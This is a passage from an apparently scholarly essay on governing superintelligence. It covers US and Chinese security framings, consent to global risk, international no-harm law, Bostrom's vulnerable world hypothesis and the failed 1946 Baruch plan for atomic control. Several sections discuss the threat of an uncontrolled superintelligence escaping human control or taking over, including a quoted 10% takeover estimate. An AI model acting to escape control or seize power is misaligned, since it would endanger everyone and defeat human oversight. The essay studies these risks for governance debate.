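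They found two main ways of talking about AI in the government texts. One is the language of threat, with a named enemy, an urgent danger and a call for exceptional measures. The other is the language of risk, in which harm might come from many sources and the government should manage it through rules and monitoring. A report by the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, which advised the president and Congress, mentioned China 696 times. Of the codes they applied to this report, about 11% were for "militarization" and about 3% for "regulation". For Biden's 2023 order, under 2% were for militarization and about 20% for regulation. Two of the 25 texts did not treat AI as a security issue.

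Scientists and technical groups mostly wrote about humanity. The Center for AI Safety's 2023 statement, for instance, put the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. *Situational Awareness* and Project 2025, a conservative programme for government, were exceptions.

The study shows that both kinds of language exist in the United States, and that an institution's job probably affects which one it uses. It cannot show much more, because the sample was small and entirely American, and the researchers chose it themselves. Texts from Trump's first term tended to use the language of threats and those from Biden's the language of risks, but Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells say they have too few texts to separate the effect of the president from that of the institution. They studied what speakers said but not whether audiences believed it, which securitization depends on. The study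 isn't fully independent support for Futerman, because he commented on drafts.

### What Washington and Beijing have said recently

Trump's language has changed somewhat since September 2026, when he told the UN that whoever wins superintelligence wins. On 20 November, the day after he met Xi Jinping in Shenzhen, he said that they had agreed to do "some joint guardrails", according to *Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026), an essay on the forum LessWrong. The US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, added that the two leaders had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions. Both remarks treat AI as something that could endanger the two countries together, though neither mentions protecting humanity as a whole.

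Four days before Trump's remark, *Qiushi*, the Chinese Communist Party's theoretical journal, warned that AI could develop goals at odds with human expectations during an "intelligence explosion" and threaten human survival. Matt Sheehan, an American researcher on Chinese AI policy, called this the strongest language on existential risk to appear in such an authoritative Chinese outlet.

The article's significance may be limited. As jacquesthibs notes, some readers may see it as the journal's own view rather than a change of policy, and it did not call for slowing down. Some Chinese readers also understand the phrase *zhineng baofa* more loosely, as a "burst" of intelligence. ChinaTalk reports that Chinese scientists generally do not picture AI rapidly and repeatedly improving itself through software alone, which is what Americans usually mean by an intelligence explosion.

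Other Chinese texts from 2026 vary a lot. Yu (2026), who heads a government research institute, used a plainly national framing in *准确把握人工智能发展前沿与竞争格局* ("Accurately grasping the AI frontier and the competitive landscape"), published in *Qiushi* in May. He repeated Xi's view that faster AI development is a strategic question for China. In *人工智能越强，我们越需要什么* ("The stronger AI gets, what do we need more?"), published a month later in another Party journal, Yang (杨, 2026) described AI as a tool with no will of its own. He worried that panic about machines replacing people could lead to strategic mistakes, and he wanted China to respond to foreign restrictions by developing its own technology.

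The scientist Zeng Yi, by contrast, told People's Daily (人民日报, 2026) that building the first superintelligence might not require international cooperation, but making it safe for all humanity would. He wanted an international body with the power to act, and preferred going a little slower to rushing into disaster. These are one researcher's opinions, but the Party's main newspaper chose to print them. China Daily's *Superintelligence development* (2026) carried the interview in English.

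After the break-in at Hugging Face, *Qiushi*'s website published Zhong Yan's (钟言, 2026) commentary *谁来背人工智能可能失控这口“锅”？* ("Who takes the blame if AI gets out of control?"). Zhong writes that more and more people see loss of control as a real risk, and that all countries should keep AI under human control. He also blames America's market-led approach for the incident and tells countries not to put their own security above that of others. This is close to what Hobson and Corry warn about. Zhong's concern for humanity may be sincere, but it also serves to criticize China's main rival and the export restrictions that America justifies on national security grounds.

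Some Chinese officials seem to have a third referent object in mind, the Party itself. The News International's *China's spy chief reveals growing fears over AI's impact on communist party* (2026) reports that in September Chen Yixin, the head of China's main intelligence agency, warned that AI could be an immediate risk to the Party's hold on power. Puel (2026), in *La grande peur de Xi face à l'IA* ("Xi's great fear of AI"), similarly sees China's AI race as inseparable from preserving Party control. A party that fears any power it cannot command has a strong reason to prevent an uncontrolled superintelligence, and The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026) reports that Chinese policymakers have been preparing for some of the same risks that worry American researchers. But the Party has just as strong a reason to want a superintelligence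 that obeys it, which would not reassure its opponents.

### Can one text use both framings?

*让人工智能这匹千里马既跑得快又跑得稳* (2026), a commentary published on *Qiushi*'s website (求是网) on 19 July, argues that China must master the core technologies to gain the initiative, and that AI should also become a public good for all humanity. Its title comes from a speech in which Xi compared AI to a fine horse that should run both fast and steadily. According to the commentary, a steady pace would bring stability "not only to one country but to the whole world".

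A government can consistently care about both national security and the security of humanity, because its nation is part of humanity and many measures help both. China can design its own chips and also offer AI training to people from poorer countries, as the commentary promises. Trump can want to win and still agree with Xi on guardrails, if the guardrails prohibit only things that neither government wants to do.

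The two framings conflict when safety would require a country to give up its lead. In the earlier two-state example, they conflicted at risks between 0.8% and about 17%, where building alone served the nation but not humanity. A government in that position cannot follow both framings, however carefully its officials word its policy.

So a useful test of an official text is what it tells the government to do when safety and winning conflict. Amodei would have democracies slow down only as far as their lead allows. The July commentary avoids the question by treating speed and steadiness as supporting each other. In November, *Qiushi* warned about human survival but did not call for a slowdown, so it is still unclear how much of its own progress China would give up to prevent the danger.

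## Who may accept a risk on everyone's behalf

A government that puts winning ahead of safety gambles with the lives of its own citizens, and also with those of billions of people who never elected it. Even if nobody could stop such a government, it might still have no right to go ahead. The argument that it has no right runs as follows:

1. Anyone exposed to a grave risk is entitled to a say in whether somebody takes it.
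2. A project to build superintelligence would expose everyone in the world to such a risk.
3. So no single state may authorize one.

The second premise depends on the earlier claims that a superintelligence's makers may lose control of it and that it could overpower any state. The first premise needs some revision before it can support the argument.

### Being affected and being endangered

Democratic theorists defend the first premise with the all-affected principle, which holds that everyone a decision affects should be able to take part in making it. Warren (2017), in *The All Affected Interests Principle*, connects the principle to the old Latin legal maxim that what touches all must be approved by all. He argues that people without a say are likely to be subject to forces they can barely control.

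Goodin (2007), in *Enfranchising All Affected Interests, and Its Alternatives*, pointed out that the all-affected principle is circular, because whom a decision affects depends on what the voters decide, which depends on who the voters are. He thought it safest to include everyone whom any possible decision might affect, which comes close to giving the whole world a vote on everything. *Democracy and the All-Affected Principle* accepts this as the only coherent reading, but objects that the principle then can't set boundaries between electorates. This objection hardly matters for superintelligence, because the risk reaches everyone.

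A more serious problem with giving everyone affected by a decision a say in it is that nearly every act affects somebody. In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), the philosopher Robert Nozick imagined four men proposing to one woman. Her answer will affect all four, but nobody thinks the five should vote on whom she marries. *Against the Principle of All Affected Interests* argues that people who use the principle to argue for global democracy don't properly explain what is wrong with being affected. The rejected suitors had no right to marry her, whereas a person killed by someone else's machine had a right to live. So we can rely on a narrower principle, that people should have a say in decisions that put their lives at serious risk.

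This principle needs a threshold, since every driver slightly endangers every pedestrian. Steigleder argues in *Risk and Rights* that an unqualified right not to be exposed to risk would have implausible consequences in a technological society. Nozick considered a probability threshold that falls as the possible harm gets worse. Sven Ove Hansson starts from a right not to be exposed to risk, but thinks a fair system of risk-taking can override it if the system benefits the person exposed.

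Driving passes Hansson's test fairly easily. Pedestrians accept the risk from other people's cars, and in return they can drive, take buses and have food delivered. A race to build superintelligence would probably fail the test. A farmer in Kenya cannot impose a similar risk on Californians, and would share in the benefits only if the winner allowed it.

### A vote, a veto or a payment

If giving everyone a say meant giving each person a veto, one objector among 8.3 billion could stop any project, and somebody would always object. The veto would also be one-sided, because a decision not to build superintelligence affects everyone too, including people with diseases it might have cured, and they could not veto that decision.

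Votes treat the two groups more evenly. In *The All Affected Principle*, Angell and Huseby discuss whether people with more at stake should have more voting power. Such weighting makes little difference for extinction, because almost everyone would lose everything, but it would matter more for an obedient superintelligence.

A majority might also vote to gamble with the lives of a minority that refused. Goodin (2011), in *Democratically Binding*, argues that an ideal democracy would let everyone vote but limit what they may vote on. Arguably, those limits would rule out a gamble that might end all future voting.

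A builder of superintelligence could pay people beforehand for bearing the risk, since it could not compensate them once they were dead. The US government values preventing a death at $13 million, which makes a 10% risk of death worth $1.3 million a person. Paying that to everyone would cost roughly 90 times what the world produces in a year, and many people would refuse the money. Nozick thought that compensation could also go to people who have to give up a risky activity for the safety of others, so a state that held back from building superintelligence might ask for something in return.

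Outsiders may stand to gain enormously from superintelligence, as supporters of building it can argue, but an expected benefit doesn't amount to consent. A surgeon who is sure that an operation would help still needs the patient's agreement, and may presume it only if the patient is unconscious. The world's population could be asked, so its consent to the risk should not be presumed.

A better reply is that outsiders would sometimes want a particular state to build superintelligence. The Brazilian woman in the earlier example would want this if a more hostile rival was likely to build it anyway. But a government that wants to race has an interest in believing that its rival will build it.

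Nobody can ask future people whether they accept a risk. Tännsjö argues in *Future People, the All Affected Principle, and the Limits of the Aggregation* that we cannot affect people several generations from now at all, so the all affected principle does not require us to include them. A well-known difficulty is that large decisions change who is later born, so few future people could complain that a decision had left them worse off, and extinction would leave nobody to complain. Still, people can have duties towards later generations without giving them votes, as a trustee has duties towards a child. The argument does not depend on future people in any case, because living people already have a strong enough claim.

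### One in a million

Suppose a state wants to run a physics experiment with a one-in-a-million chance of ending human life. The expected death toll among people now alive is 8,300. Each person's risk is tiny, about the same as the average person's chance of dying in any given hour. At the American valuation of a statistical life, about $13 million, compensating each person for the risk would cost $13.

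Most people would probably agree to the experiment if it promised a cure for malaria, which kills about 600,000 people a year. If it promised only a more precise measurement of some particle, the risk looks far too high, since nobody would fund a measurement that was certain to kill 8,300 people. So a threshold based only on probability is not enough. It also matters what the exposed people would get in return, and whether losing everyone at once is worse than losing the same expected number separately. It probably is much worse, because nobody would be left to recover.

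The estimate may also be wrong. *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (Bostrom, 2019) describes how the physicist Edward Teller worried in 1942 that an atomic explosion might set off a self-sustaining reaction in the air or the sea. Robert Oppenheimer, who led the Los Alamos laboratory, ordered calculations. They indicated that this would not happen, and the first nuclear test confirmed them. But before the Castle Bravo test in 1954, American scientists predicted an explosion of 4 to 8 megatons and got 15, because they had wrongly assumed that one form of lithium would not contribute.

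Suppose there is a one-in-1,000 chance that the experimenters have made a mistake like that, and that a mistake would mean a 1% chance of disaster. This alone adds a risk of one in 100,000, ten times the official figure. Other countries could therefore reasonably insist that independent scientists check the calculation before the experiment goes ahead.

Bostrom also imagines that the wartime calculations had shown a 1% chance of igniting the atmosphere, and that settling the question would have taken another ten years. The project's leaders might still have gone ahead because they feared Hitler would get the bomb first. A few people would then have secretly accepted the risk for everyone on Earth. Christiano's estimate of a 10% chance of an AI takeover within a year is 100,000 times higher than one in a million. People can reasonably disagree about the threshold, but it is hard to see how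 a 10% risk could fall below it. A state that thinks its own project is far safer than that is not an impartial judge of the risk.

### The duty not to harm other countries

In the early twentieth century, fumes from a smelter at Trail, in Canada, damaged land across the border in the United States. According to UNEP, the UN's environment agency, an arbitration tribunal awarded $78,000 in compensation in 1938. In 1941 the tribunal ruled that no state has the right to use its territory, or let others use it, in a way that causes serious injury by fumes in another state, but it did not close the smelter.

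Lawyers call the general form of this the no-harm rule. In July 2025 the International Court of Justice, the UN's main court, traced it to a 1949 judgment and applied it to climate change. The court held that the duty to prevent significant environmental harm extends to global concerns, rejecting some governments' argument that it covered only direct harm from one country to another. States must assess risks, take precautions and, where appropriate, notify and consult one another. The more likely and serious the harm, the more care they must take, according to Völkerrechtsblog, a blog on international law.

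States owe these duties to the international community as a whole, according to *A landmark climate verdict*, a summary by the law firm Gilbert + Tobin. The ICJ's advisory opinion does not bind them, according to Freshfields' *ICJ issues landmark advisory opinion on States' legal obligations*, though it is an authoritative reading of the law.

But this is a duty of care, so a state that takes every reasonable precaution and still causes a disaster has not broken it. The International Law Commission's *Prevention of Transboundary Harm from Hazardous Activities* (2001), a set of draft articles by a UN body of legal experts, gives threatened states a right to be involved in managing the risk but no right to veto the activity. Similarly, someone whose neighbour stores fireworks might be able to demand a fireproof shed but not to forbid the fireworks.

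The articles fit superintelligence only partly. They cover a low probability of disastrous harm, but only if the harm follows from the physical nature of the activity and not from a later policy decision. In the Commission's example of a weapons stockpile, the articles cover the danger that it blows up by accident but not the danger that its owner starts a war. They would therefore not cover a government's use of an obedient superintelligence against a rival. An uncontrolled superintelligence looks more like the accidental explosion, though lawyers could argue at length about whether harm done by software is a "physical consequence" of running it.

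A state could not excuse itself merely by pointing to its own weak laws. The Commission cites the nineteenth-century Alabama case, in which the United States blamed Britain for failing to stop warships from leaving to fight in the American Civil War. Britain argued that it owed only the care governments ordinarily take in their domestic affairs, but the tribunal was not convinced.

An opponent of superintelligence might argue that if no known precaution can keep it under control, reasonable care means not building it. This seems to be the best way to derive something like a right to refuse from existing law. But the state that wants to build it would be the first to judge whether its own precautions were good enough, and if it was wrong, a court ruling would come too late to help anyone.

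### A world power with no outside

Someone can accept that everyone has a claim to be consulted without wanting a global authority to act on that claim. Immanuel Kant wanted lasting peace between states, but in 1795 he preferred a federation of free states to a single world monarchy. He thought laws lose force as a government's territory grows, and that a "soulless despotism" would eventually collapse into anarchy.

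*Cosmopolitan Case Against World Government*, by the legal scholar Ilya Somin for the Cato Institute, argues that people could not escape a bad world government by moving, as they can leave a badly governed country. Somin expects voters, who already know little about what their national governments do, to know even less about a world government. They would also have very little influence over it. A country of five million people would have about 0.06% of the world's population, so its voters could not remove the government on their own even if they all wanted to.

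The economist Bryan Caplan worries most about tyranny. In a post on Econlib (2008), an economics website, he guessed that there is a 5% chance that a totalitarian world government will emerge in the next thousand years and last at least a thousand. He also warned that people who turn to world government to prevent other catastrophes might bring this one about. In Econlib (2005), he explained why such a regime might last. Totalitarian states tend to soften when new leaders take over. While freer countries exist, a regime has to let its future leaders learn about them or fall behind, and what they learn can weaken their faith in the system. A world state would have no freer countries to learn from or keep up with.

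This is a serious objection to a world government, but a much weaker one to a body that could only inspect data centres and stop certain projects. Separate countries would still exist, with their own armies, elections and borders that people could cross, so the outside pressure in Caplan's argument would remain. The body would become far more dangerous if it built a superintelligence of its own, or gained forces strong enough to coerce the great powers on other matters.

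The danger of world tyranny also applies to the national route. If an obedient superintelligence gave one state a decisive strategic advantage, foreigners could not vote that state out and might have nowhere to go, which is what Somin and Caplan fear. Those who want one state to build superintelligence first cannot cite this danger against a global inspectorate without explaining why that state would be safer.

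### The Vulnerable World Hypothesis

Nick Bostrom gives the best-known argument for strengthening global authority despite these dangers. He compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most have been white (beneficial) or grey (mixed), but one might be black, a technology that destroys the civilization that invents it. The argument has roughly these steps:

1. If technology keeps developing, it will at some point make the devastation of civilization extremely likely, unless the world leaves its "semi-anarchic default condition".
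2. Technology will probably keep developing, because a general halt is unrealistic and would itself be extremely costly.
3. The world can reliably leave that condition only through much stronger policing within states, much stronger governance above them, or both.
4. So there is a considerable reason to want those powers.

Only the first step states the hypothesis itself. Devastation means at least 15% of the world's population dying, or world output falling by more than half for over a decade. In the default condition, states cannot reliably stop every small group from breaking the law, and no mechanism reliably makes states cooperate when their vital interests are at stake. People and governments also have a wide range of motives, and a few are willing to destroy civilization even at great cost to themselves.

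Bostrom leaves open whether the hypothesis is true, though he thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that it is false. He also concedes that a world government captured by a bad ideology could permanently end political progress. He does not say whether the powers he describes would be worth having overall.

The powers the world needs depend on the danger. If anyone could make a nuclear bomb from glass, metal and a battery, governments might have to watch everybody. Bostrom imagines citizens wearing cameras and microphones around their necks, at perhaps $140 a person each year. In a race to build superintelligence, which he mentions in a note, the danger comes from a few powerful actors, so watching ordinary citizens would do little about it. For dangers of this kind, he proposes a reliable way to make states cooperate.

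Critics have attacked several of the steps. Hanson (2018), in *Vulnerable world hypothesis*, doubts that technology is making the world more vulnerable and warns against relying too much on governance. *On the Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, objects that few people want a catastrophe and that continued development is not guaranteed. The first objection applies to homemade bombs but not to a race between states, because racing states can cause a disaster that none of them wants. The second is more useful, because Bostrom himself allows that people can give up particular dangerous technologies, and a world that gave up superintelligence could continue with most other research.

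In *Metatechnological mapping and the Ye Wenjie effect*, Ćirković proposes mapping possible technologies in advance so that people can identify the catastrophic ones and avoid developing them. He adds that totalitarian rule breeds people who want to destroy civilization, so heavy surveillance could create some of the danger it was meant to remove. People have already identified the danger of superintelligence, but states still disagree about whether to develop it.

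Bostrom argues against waiting until a danger is obvious before creating the powers to deal with it. He points out that both Cold War superpowers accepted that nuclear war was a real danger, yet decades of effort produced only limited disarmament. The time between seeing a new danger and needing an institution to stop it could be much shorter than that.

Whether a stronger global authority is worth its own risk depends on how likely and how bad the harms it would prevent and cause are. Suppose, for illustration, that a global body would cut the chance of an uncontrolled superintelligence killing everyone from 10% to 2%, but would add five percentage points to the chance of a lasting world tyranny. The body would be worth having unless the tyranny was more than 1.6 times as bad as extinction. If the original risk was only 1% and the body removed all of it, while adding the same risk of tyranny,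 it would be a mistake if tyranny was more than a fifth as bad as extinction. People who disagree about global authority may therefore agree about how bad tyranny would be and differ mainly over how likely a loss of control is, or how much power the body would need.

Bostrom's argument also leaves open who should hold that power. He notes that, for his hypothesis, one dominant superpower able to impose safety on everyone else in an emergency would do as well as a global institution. Anyone who accepts the argument about consent would find the superpower worse, because most of the people it protected would have had no say.

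## The 1946 plan to put atomic energy under international control

In 1946 the United States was the only country with atomic bombs, and it could have tried to keep its monopoly by force. Instead it proposed an international authority that would own the world's uranium mines and the plants that made bomb material, and it offered to give up its own bombs once the authority was working. The plan had failed by early 1947. It is still the only serious attempt to put a weapon of this kind under an authority above national governments, so both sides of the argument about governing superintelligence cite it.

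### Why inspectors would not be enough

In January 1946 the US State Department began studying how an international body could control atomic energy. Five consultants did most of the work. One was Robert Oppenheimer, and the others came from a public power agency, a telephone company, a chemical company and General Electric. The result is usually called the Acheson–Lilienthal report, after Dean Acheson, the under secretary of state, who led the committee above the consultants, and David Lilienthal, who chaired them.

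In *A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy*, Barnard, Oppenheimer and colleagues (1946) unanimously concluded that a system in which every state promised not to make bombs and inspectors checked could not work if governments still ran their own atomic industries. Most of the steps that lead from a uranium mine to a power station also lead to a bomb, so inspectors would have to watch lawful plants all the time in case someone diverted material. A single uranium enrichment plant would need about 300 inspectors. Inspectors would have to check people as well as instruments, and keep track of where scientists and probably even students were working.

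The consultants doubted that capable people would want to be inspectors, since the job would consist largely of auditing and looking for bad faith. But inspectors would have to be very capable, because they couldn't search intelligently for a factory that worked on a principle they had never heard of. They would also be publicly questioning a government's honesty with each inspection. And as long as states competed for uranium, each would suspect the others of cheating and so have a reason to cheat first.

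The 1946 plan proposed an Atomic Development Authority under the United Nations. It would own or lease every useful deposit of uranium and thorium, run the mines and refineries, and operate the plants that enriched uranium or made plutonium. Only the Authority could do research on atomic explosives, so that it would always know at least as much as anyone trying to evade it. Countries and companies could do the safer work under licence, including most research and some power generation.

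Inspection would then be much easier. If only the Authority could lawfully mine uranium, any other uranium mine would itself be a warning, and nobody would need to work out what its owners intended. This depended on uranium being the only natural material that can sustain a chain reaction.

The Authority would have no significant army, so a government could always seize the plants on its territory. The consultants therefore wanted to spread the plants among several countries. A seizure would alert the other countries, which could then take over similar plants on their own territory.

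As part of the plan, the consultants hoped to "denature" reactor fuel by mixing in something that would make it very hard to use in a bomb. *International Control of Powerful Technology* (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021), a study of the episode's lessons for controlling AI, describes this as a speculative fix that other scientists criticised almost immediately and that never worked out.

### Baruch's plan and Gromyko's

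President Truman chose Bernard Baruch, a 75-year-old financier whom Congress trusted, to present the American proposal to the UN Atomic Energy Commission. In his speech on 14 June 1946, reproduced in Atomic Archive's *The Baruch Plan* (1946), Baruch demanded "immediate, swift, and sure punishment" for any state that broke the rules. The UN Charter let each of the five great powers veto such a punishment, and Baruch wanted to remove the veto in atomic matters. He warned that a government that seized one of the Authority's plants might have a bomb within 12 months, leaving little time for debate.

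He also said the United States would stop making bombs and dispose of its existing ones only after the system of control was working. One of the Authority's earliest tasks would be to survey the world's uranium, so the Americans would learn where the Soviet Union's uranium was before giving up much themselves, and could then abandon the plan. Zaidi and Dafoe call this a "hidden U.S. veto".

*Negotiating International Control*, by the US Department of Energy's historians, says that Baruch made one major change to the earlier report, on enforcement. That seems closer to the two texts than Zaidi and Dafoe's account, which counts the early survey among his changes. Barnard and colleagues had also put raw materials first in the earlier report. They had left open when the United States would stop making bombs, and had pointed out that it would still have the advantage if the plan broke down partway.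 Baruch did make the American position on the bombs more explicit.

Andrei Gromyko, the Soviet delegate, proposed roughly the reverse order five days later. States would first ban atomic weapons and destroy all existing ones within three months (Wu, 1972, *The Baruch Plan*, a study for the US Congress). Each state would punish violators under its own laws. Meanwhile, a committee would study how to ensure compliance, and the veto would stay. This would have required the United States to disarm before anyone could check what the Soviet Union was doing. The Dutch delegate, van Kleffens, replied with a list of earlier bans that had failed, including one on poisoning wells (*Soviet's Proposal*, Papers Past).

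An example with invented numbers shows why the order mattered so much. Suppose a completed agreement is worth 10 to each state, and *q* is the chance that the other side carries it out. The Soviet Union loses 20 if it reveals its mines and the Americans then withdraw. It should agree only if 10*q* is more than 20(1 − *q*), which means *q* must be above two-thirds. In Gromyko's order, the United States takes the first risk. If it would lose 40 by scrapping its bombs while the Soviet Union secretly built some, it needs *q* to be above 80%. But if the two could trade small concessions, so that neither ever had more than 5 at risk, each would only need *q* to be above one-third.

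Small, equal concessions were hard to find in 1946 because the United States and the Soviet Union had different things to give up. The United States could have dismantled its bombs a few at a time, but it would have kept its monopoly as long as it had even a few left. If the Soviet Union had revealed where its mines were, it could not have made their locations secret again.

Barnard and colleagues had foreseen the difficulty, writing that the order and timing "may be decisive for the acceptability of the international controls". They left these decisions to the negotiators, but there was little negotiation. In July Gromyko said that the Soviet government could not accept the American proposals "either as a whole or in their separate parts".

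On 20 December the Commission approved the American plan in principle by 10 votes to 0, with Poland abstaining and Gromyko withdrawing from the discussion, according to The Harvard Crimson's *Formula for U.S. Atomic Control Approved by U.N. Commission* (1946). On 30 December it approved the full report, again by 10 votes to 0, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. A cable sent home that day by the Australian Delegation, United Nations (1946), lists Gromyko's main objections: the report did not clearly place the control system under the Security Council, its proposals on the veto amounted to rewriting the UN Charter, and a decision to prohibit atomic weapons should have come first.

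The report passed despite the abstentions and went to the Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto. According to Wu, the talks dragged on. In 1948 the General Assembly approved the plan by 40 votes to 6, but the vote was not binding. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949, and in November the Assembly suspended the Commission's work.

### Why it failed

The simplest explanation is that Stalin wanted a bomb. He had launched a crash programme in August 1945, ten months before Baruch presented the American plan. In the Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan*, the historian David Holloway draws on documents from Stalin's files. Stalin followed the talks closely, but Holloway thinks this does not show that Stalin considered an agreement possible or desirable. Stalin also wanted to deny the Americans any political gain from their monopoly, so it made sense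 for him to criticise their plan and offer a reasonable-sounding alternative. Forty years later Gromyko said he was certain that Stalin would not have given up building his own bomb.

A crash programme does not prove that Stalin would have refused every deal, since the Americans also kept making bombs while they negotiated. On 1 July 1946, 17 days after Baruch's speech, they carried out the first nuclear test since the war, according to Atomic Archive's *The Beginnings of the Cold War*. Henry Wallace, Truman's commerce secretary, complained that the Soviet Union had only two cards, its uranium and the secrecy of its research, and that the Americans wanted to see both before deciding whether to go on with the game. *Pravda*, in its first detailed attack on the plan, also asked why the United States could go on making bombs through most of the process.

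American officials had little reason to offer more, because many of them expected the United States to stay ahead for years. One war plan assumed the atomic monopoly would probably last until 1956. General Leslie Groves, who had run the Manhattan Project, likened Soviet industry to an oxcart and America's to an automobile. According to Zaidi and Dafoe, by the middle of 1946 the administration had given up whatever hope it had of an agreement and was negotiating only for propaganda. The Department of Energy's historians give a more sympathetic account, in which the United States was rapidly bringing its troops home, feared the Soviet army in Europe, and would not give up its deterrent without adequate controls. They also say the Soviet Union never showed any intention of negotiating seriously.

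Soviet fear of inspection would have been a problem even with more goodwill. Inspectors with enough access to reassure Washington would also have revealed targets for American bombers, and Stalin disliked the presence of foreigners. Yet in November 1946 he approved a proposal for permanent international control with "special inspection bodies". A scientific adviser had warned that Soviet diplomats looked weak because they seemed to oppose all inspection. The concession may therefore have been for show, and Wu quotes a historian who found Soviet statements on the form of control deliberately vague.

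Sears's explanation is that each side came to fear losing the race more than the bomb itself. This fits the Americans better than Stalin. Zaidi and Dafoe find little sign that he ever feared the bomb's effects or an arms race, so he may never have seen the bomb as a threat to humanity as a whole.

The veto got more attention than it deserved. If a great power broke the treaty, the only real punishment would have been war, and a veto in the Security Council could not have stopped the others from fighting. Zaidi and Dafoe therefore consider it strategically irrelevant. The Department of Energy's historians, however, treat the Soviet refusal to give up the veto as one reason for the final deadlock. Both views may be right, since two governments can refuse to back down in public over a point that makes no military difference.

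Zaidi and Dafoe conclude that the failure was "overdetermined", meaning that it had so many causes that removing one would not have saved the plan. They think better diplomacy would probably have made no difference, and that only very different circumstances might have, such as Stalin's death in 1945 or two powers of equal strength. Holloway's evidence suggests a simpler explanation, that Stalin was never going to give up his bomb. If so, the other causes hardly mattered. But Gromyko also said that Stalin "well understood that Truman would not give up atomic weapons", and we can't know what Stalin would have done if he had believed Truman would.

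### What each side can take from it

People who want global control of superintelligence can point out how quickly a radical idea became official policy. Baruch gave his speech only ten months after Hiroshima. Even Groves signed the letter recommending the consultants' work, although he thought the United States could give up the bomb only if somebody found an enforceable way to outlaw war. Zaidi and Dafoe think such proposals get a hearing when a technology is spectacularly disruptive and people feel international politics is in crisis.

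The American government adopted a plan that required it to give up little at first. General Leslie Groves could sign it because the United States would give up its bombs last. The speed with which the government adopted the plan therefore shows that a government may quickly propose a global authority, but it is much weaker evidence that a government would obey one.

The claim that the order of steps was decisive is also only partly right. The proposed order was bad enough to make the plan unacceptable to Moscow, but Moscow might have rejected the plan even with a better order. ControlAI's *Cold War to Code War* takes the failure as evidence that countries resist giving up sovereignty even when doing so would be best for humanity. Signore Galilei's *The failed plan to centralize the world's nukes* (2026), a blog post that applies the history to superintelligence, suggests that one powerful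 monopoly over a dangerous technology may be much less feasible than partial, targeted enforcement.

In the 1946 talks, the Soviet Union would not agree to forgo a weapon that its rival already had. The talks did not test the claim, made by people who favour national control, that great powers do not surrender a decisive weapon, because the United States never reached the stage at which it had promised to give up its bombs. Governments today would be making the kind of promise asked of the Soviet Union, but no state has a superintelligence yet, so none would be promising not to build something a rival already had. That should make the promise easier to keep, though how much easier is unknown.

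### When the weapon may destroy its owner

A guarded atomic bomb does nothing until someone uses it, so the United States could safely keep its bombs until the last stage of the plan. A state that kept an uncontrolled superintelligence that long would be in danger the whole time. A government that believed this would not see giving up the system as giving up a weapon, so we could infer little about what it would do from the history of great powers refusing to give up their weapons.

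A government might not believe that superintelligence is dangerous. Officials in 1946 had seen what happened to Hiroshima, and many still worried more about their rivals than about the bomb. Zaidi and Dafoe note that the danger of AI accidents is harder to see, depends more on theory and can sound far-fetched.

This difference also weakens the case for copying the Atomic Development Authority. International ownership was meant to deal with hostile motives, since a plutonium plant is less frightening if no single nation's military runs it. Joint ownership of an AI project would not make a superintelligence with the wrong aims any safer. Spreading the plants among several countries would have protected everyone against a seizure, but spreading copies of a superintelligence would create more places where somebody could lose control of it.

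### When private firms hold it

In 1946 the US government owned the bombs and the plants that made them, so it could offer them in a negotiation. Today private companies own most frontier AI, so a US president who wanted to put it under an international body would first need power over those companies.

The domestic fight could damage the international effort. While the UN Commission was meeting, Congress was deciding whether soldiers or civilians should run atomic energy in the United States. According to Zaidi and Dafoe, the argument split the scientists who supported international control and took up much of their time. The law Congress passed in August 1946 also barred the government from giving Britain the help the British thought it had promised them during the war.

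Atomic energy had hardly any commercial uses in 1946, whereas businesses all over the world already depend on AI. An authority that took over every dangerous AI activity would take over a large, profitable industry, and its owners would object. Even in 1946, Baruch's team of businessmen gave private companies a larger role in mining uranium than the consultants had wanted. On the other hand, a government's generals may have less reason to resist restrictions on a company's unreleased model than the dismantling of their own forces.

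### When two rivals are close

Zaidi and Dafoe think a bargain would have been easier if the two superpowers had been equally strong, since each could then have given up the same things at the same time. The United States and China are much closer in AI than the United States and the Soviet Union were in atomic weapons in 1946. Both have capable models and could open data centres to inspectors on the same day.

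However, the United States has nine times as much computing power as China by the earlier estimate, so even a simple cut would raise the old problem of who gives up what. If the United States has 9 units and China has 1, China might reasonably dislike both a proportional cut and an equal one. Halving each country's share would leave 4.5 and 0.5 units, which keeps the American advantage at nine to one. Taking 0.5 units from each would leave 8.5 and 0.5, which increases it to 17 to one.

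There is also less time to catch a country cheating if it is already close to building the technology. Baruch thought a country starting from nothing would need several years to build a bomb, whereas Aschenbrenner objected to an AI treaty on the grounds that a few months of secret work might be enough.

A clear leader is instead tempted to attack before its rival catches up. In 1949 the military analyst George Eliot wanted the United States to give Moscow an ultimatum to accept the Baruch Plan or have its atomic plants bombed. Even the philosopher Bertrand Russell, a famous pacifist, called for threatening war. Zaidi and Dafoe list several reasons why no attack came. The public was tired of war, the United States had only 13 bombs at the end of 1947, and its planners did not know where to find many of the targets. A government today could probably find its rival's largest data centres fairly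 easily, but China, unlike the Soviet Union before 1949, could retaliate with nuclear weapons.

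## Deterrence, inspection and bans as models

After the 1946 plan failed, governments kept their nuclear weapons and relied on the threat of retaliation to stop one another from using them. They later added a treaty to stop the weapons from spreading, and banned biological and chemical weapons altogether. People who want to control superintelligence have borrowed from all of these approaches.

### Nuclear deterrence

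By the late 1960s the United States and the Soviet Union each had enough missiles in submarines and underground silos to destroy the other even after suffering a surprise attack. Strategists called this mutual assured destruction. A government that attacked first would lose its own cities, so neither had a good reason to do so.

Tan expresses this as a formula. Let π be the chance that a first strike destroys all the enemy's weapons, D the damage from retaliation if it doesn't, and I the cost of the attack itself. Attacking is worthwhile only if winning is worth more than

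V* = (I + (1 − π)D) / π.

If I is 1 and D, the damage from retaliation, is 100, a strike with a 99% chance of success makes sense once winning is worth about 2. With a 10% chance of success, winning would have to be worth 910, about nine times D.

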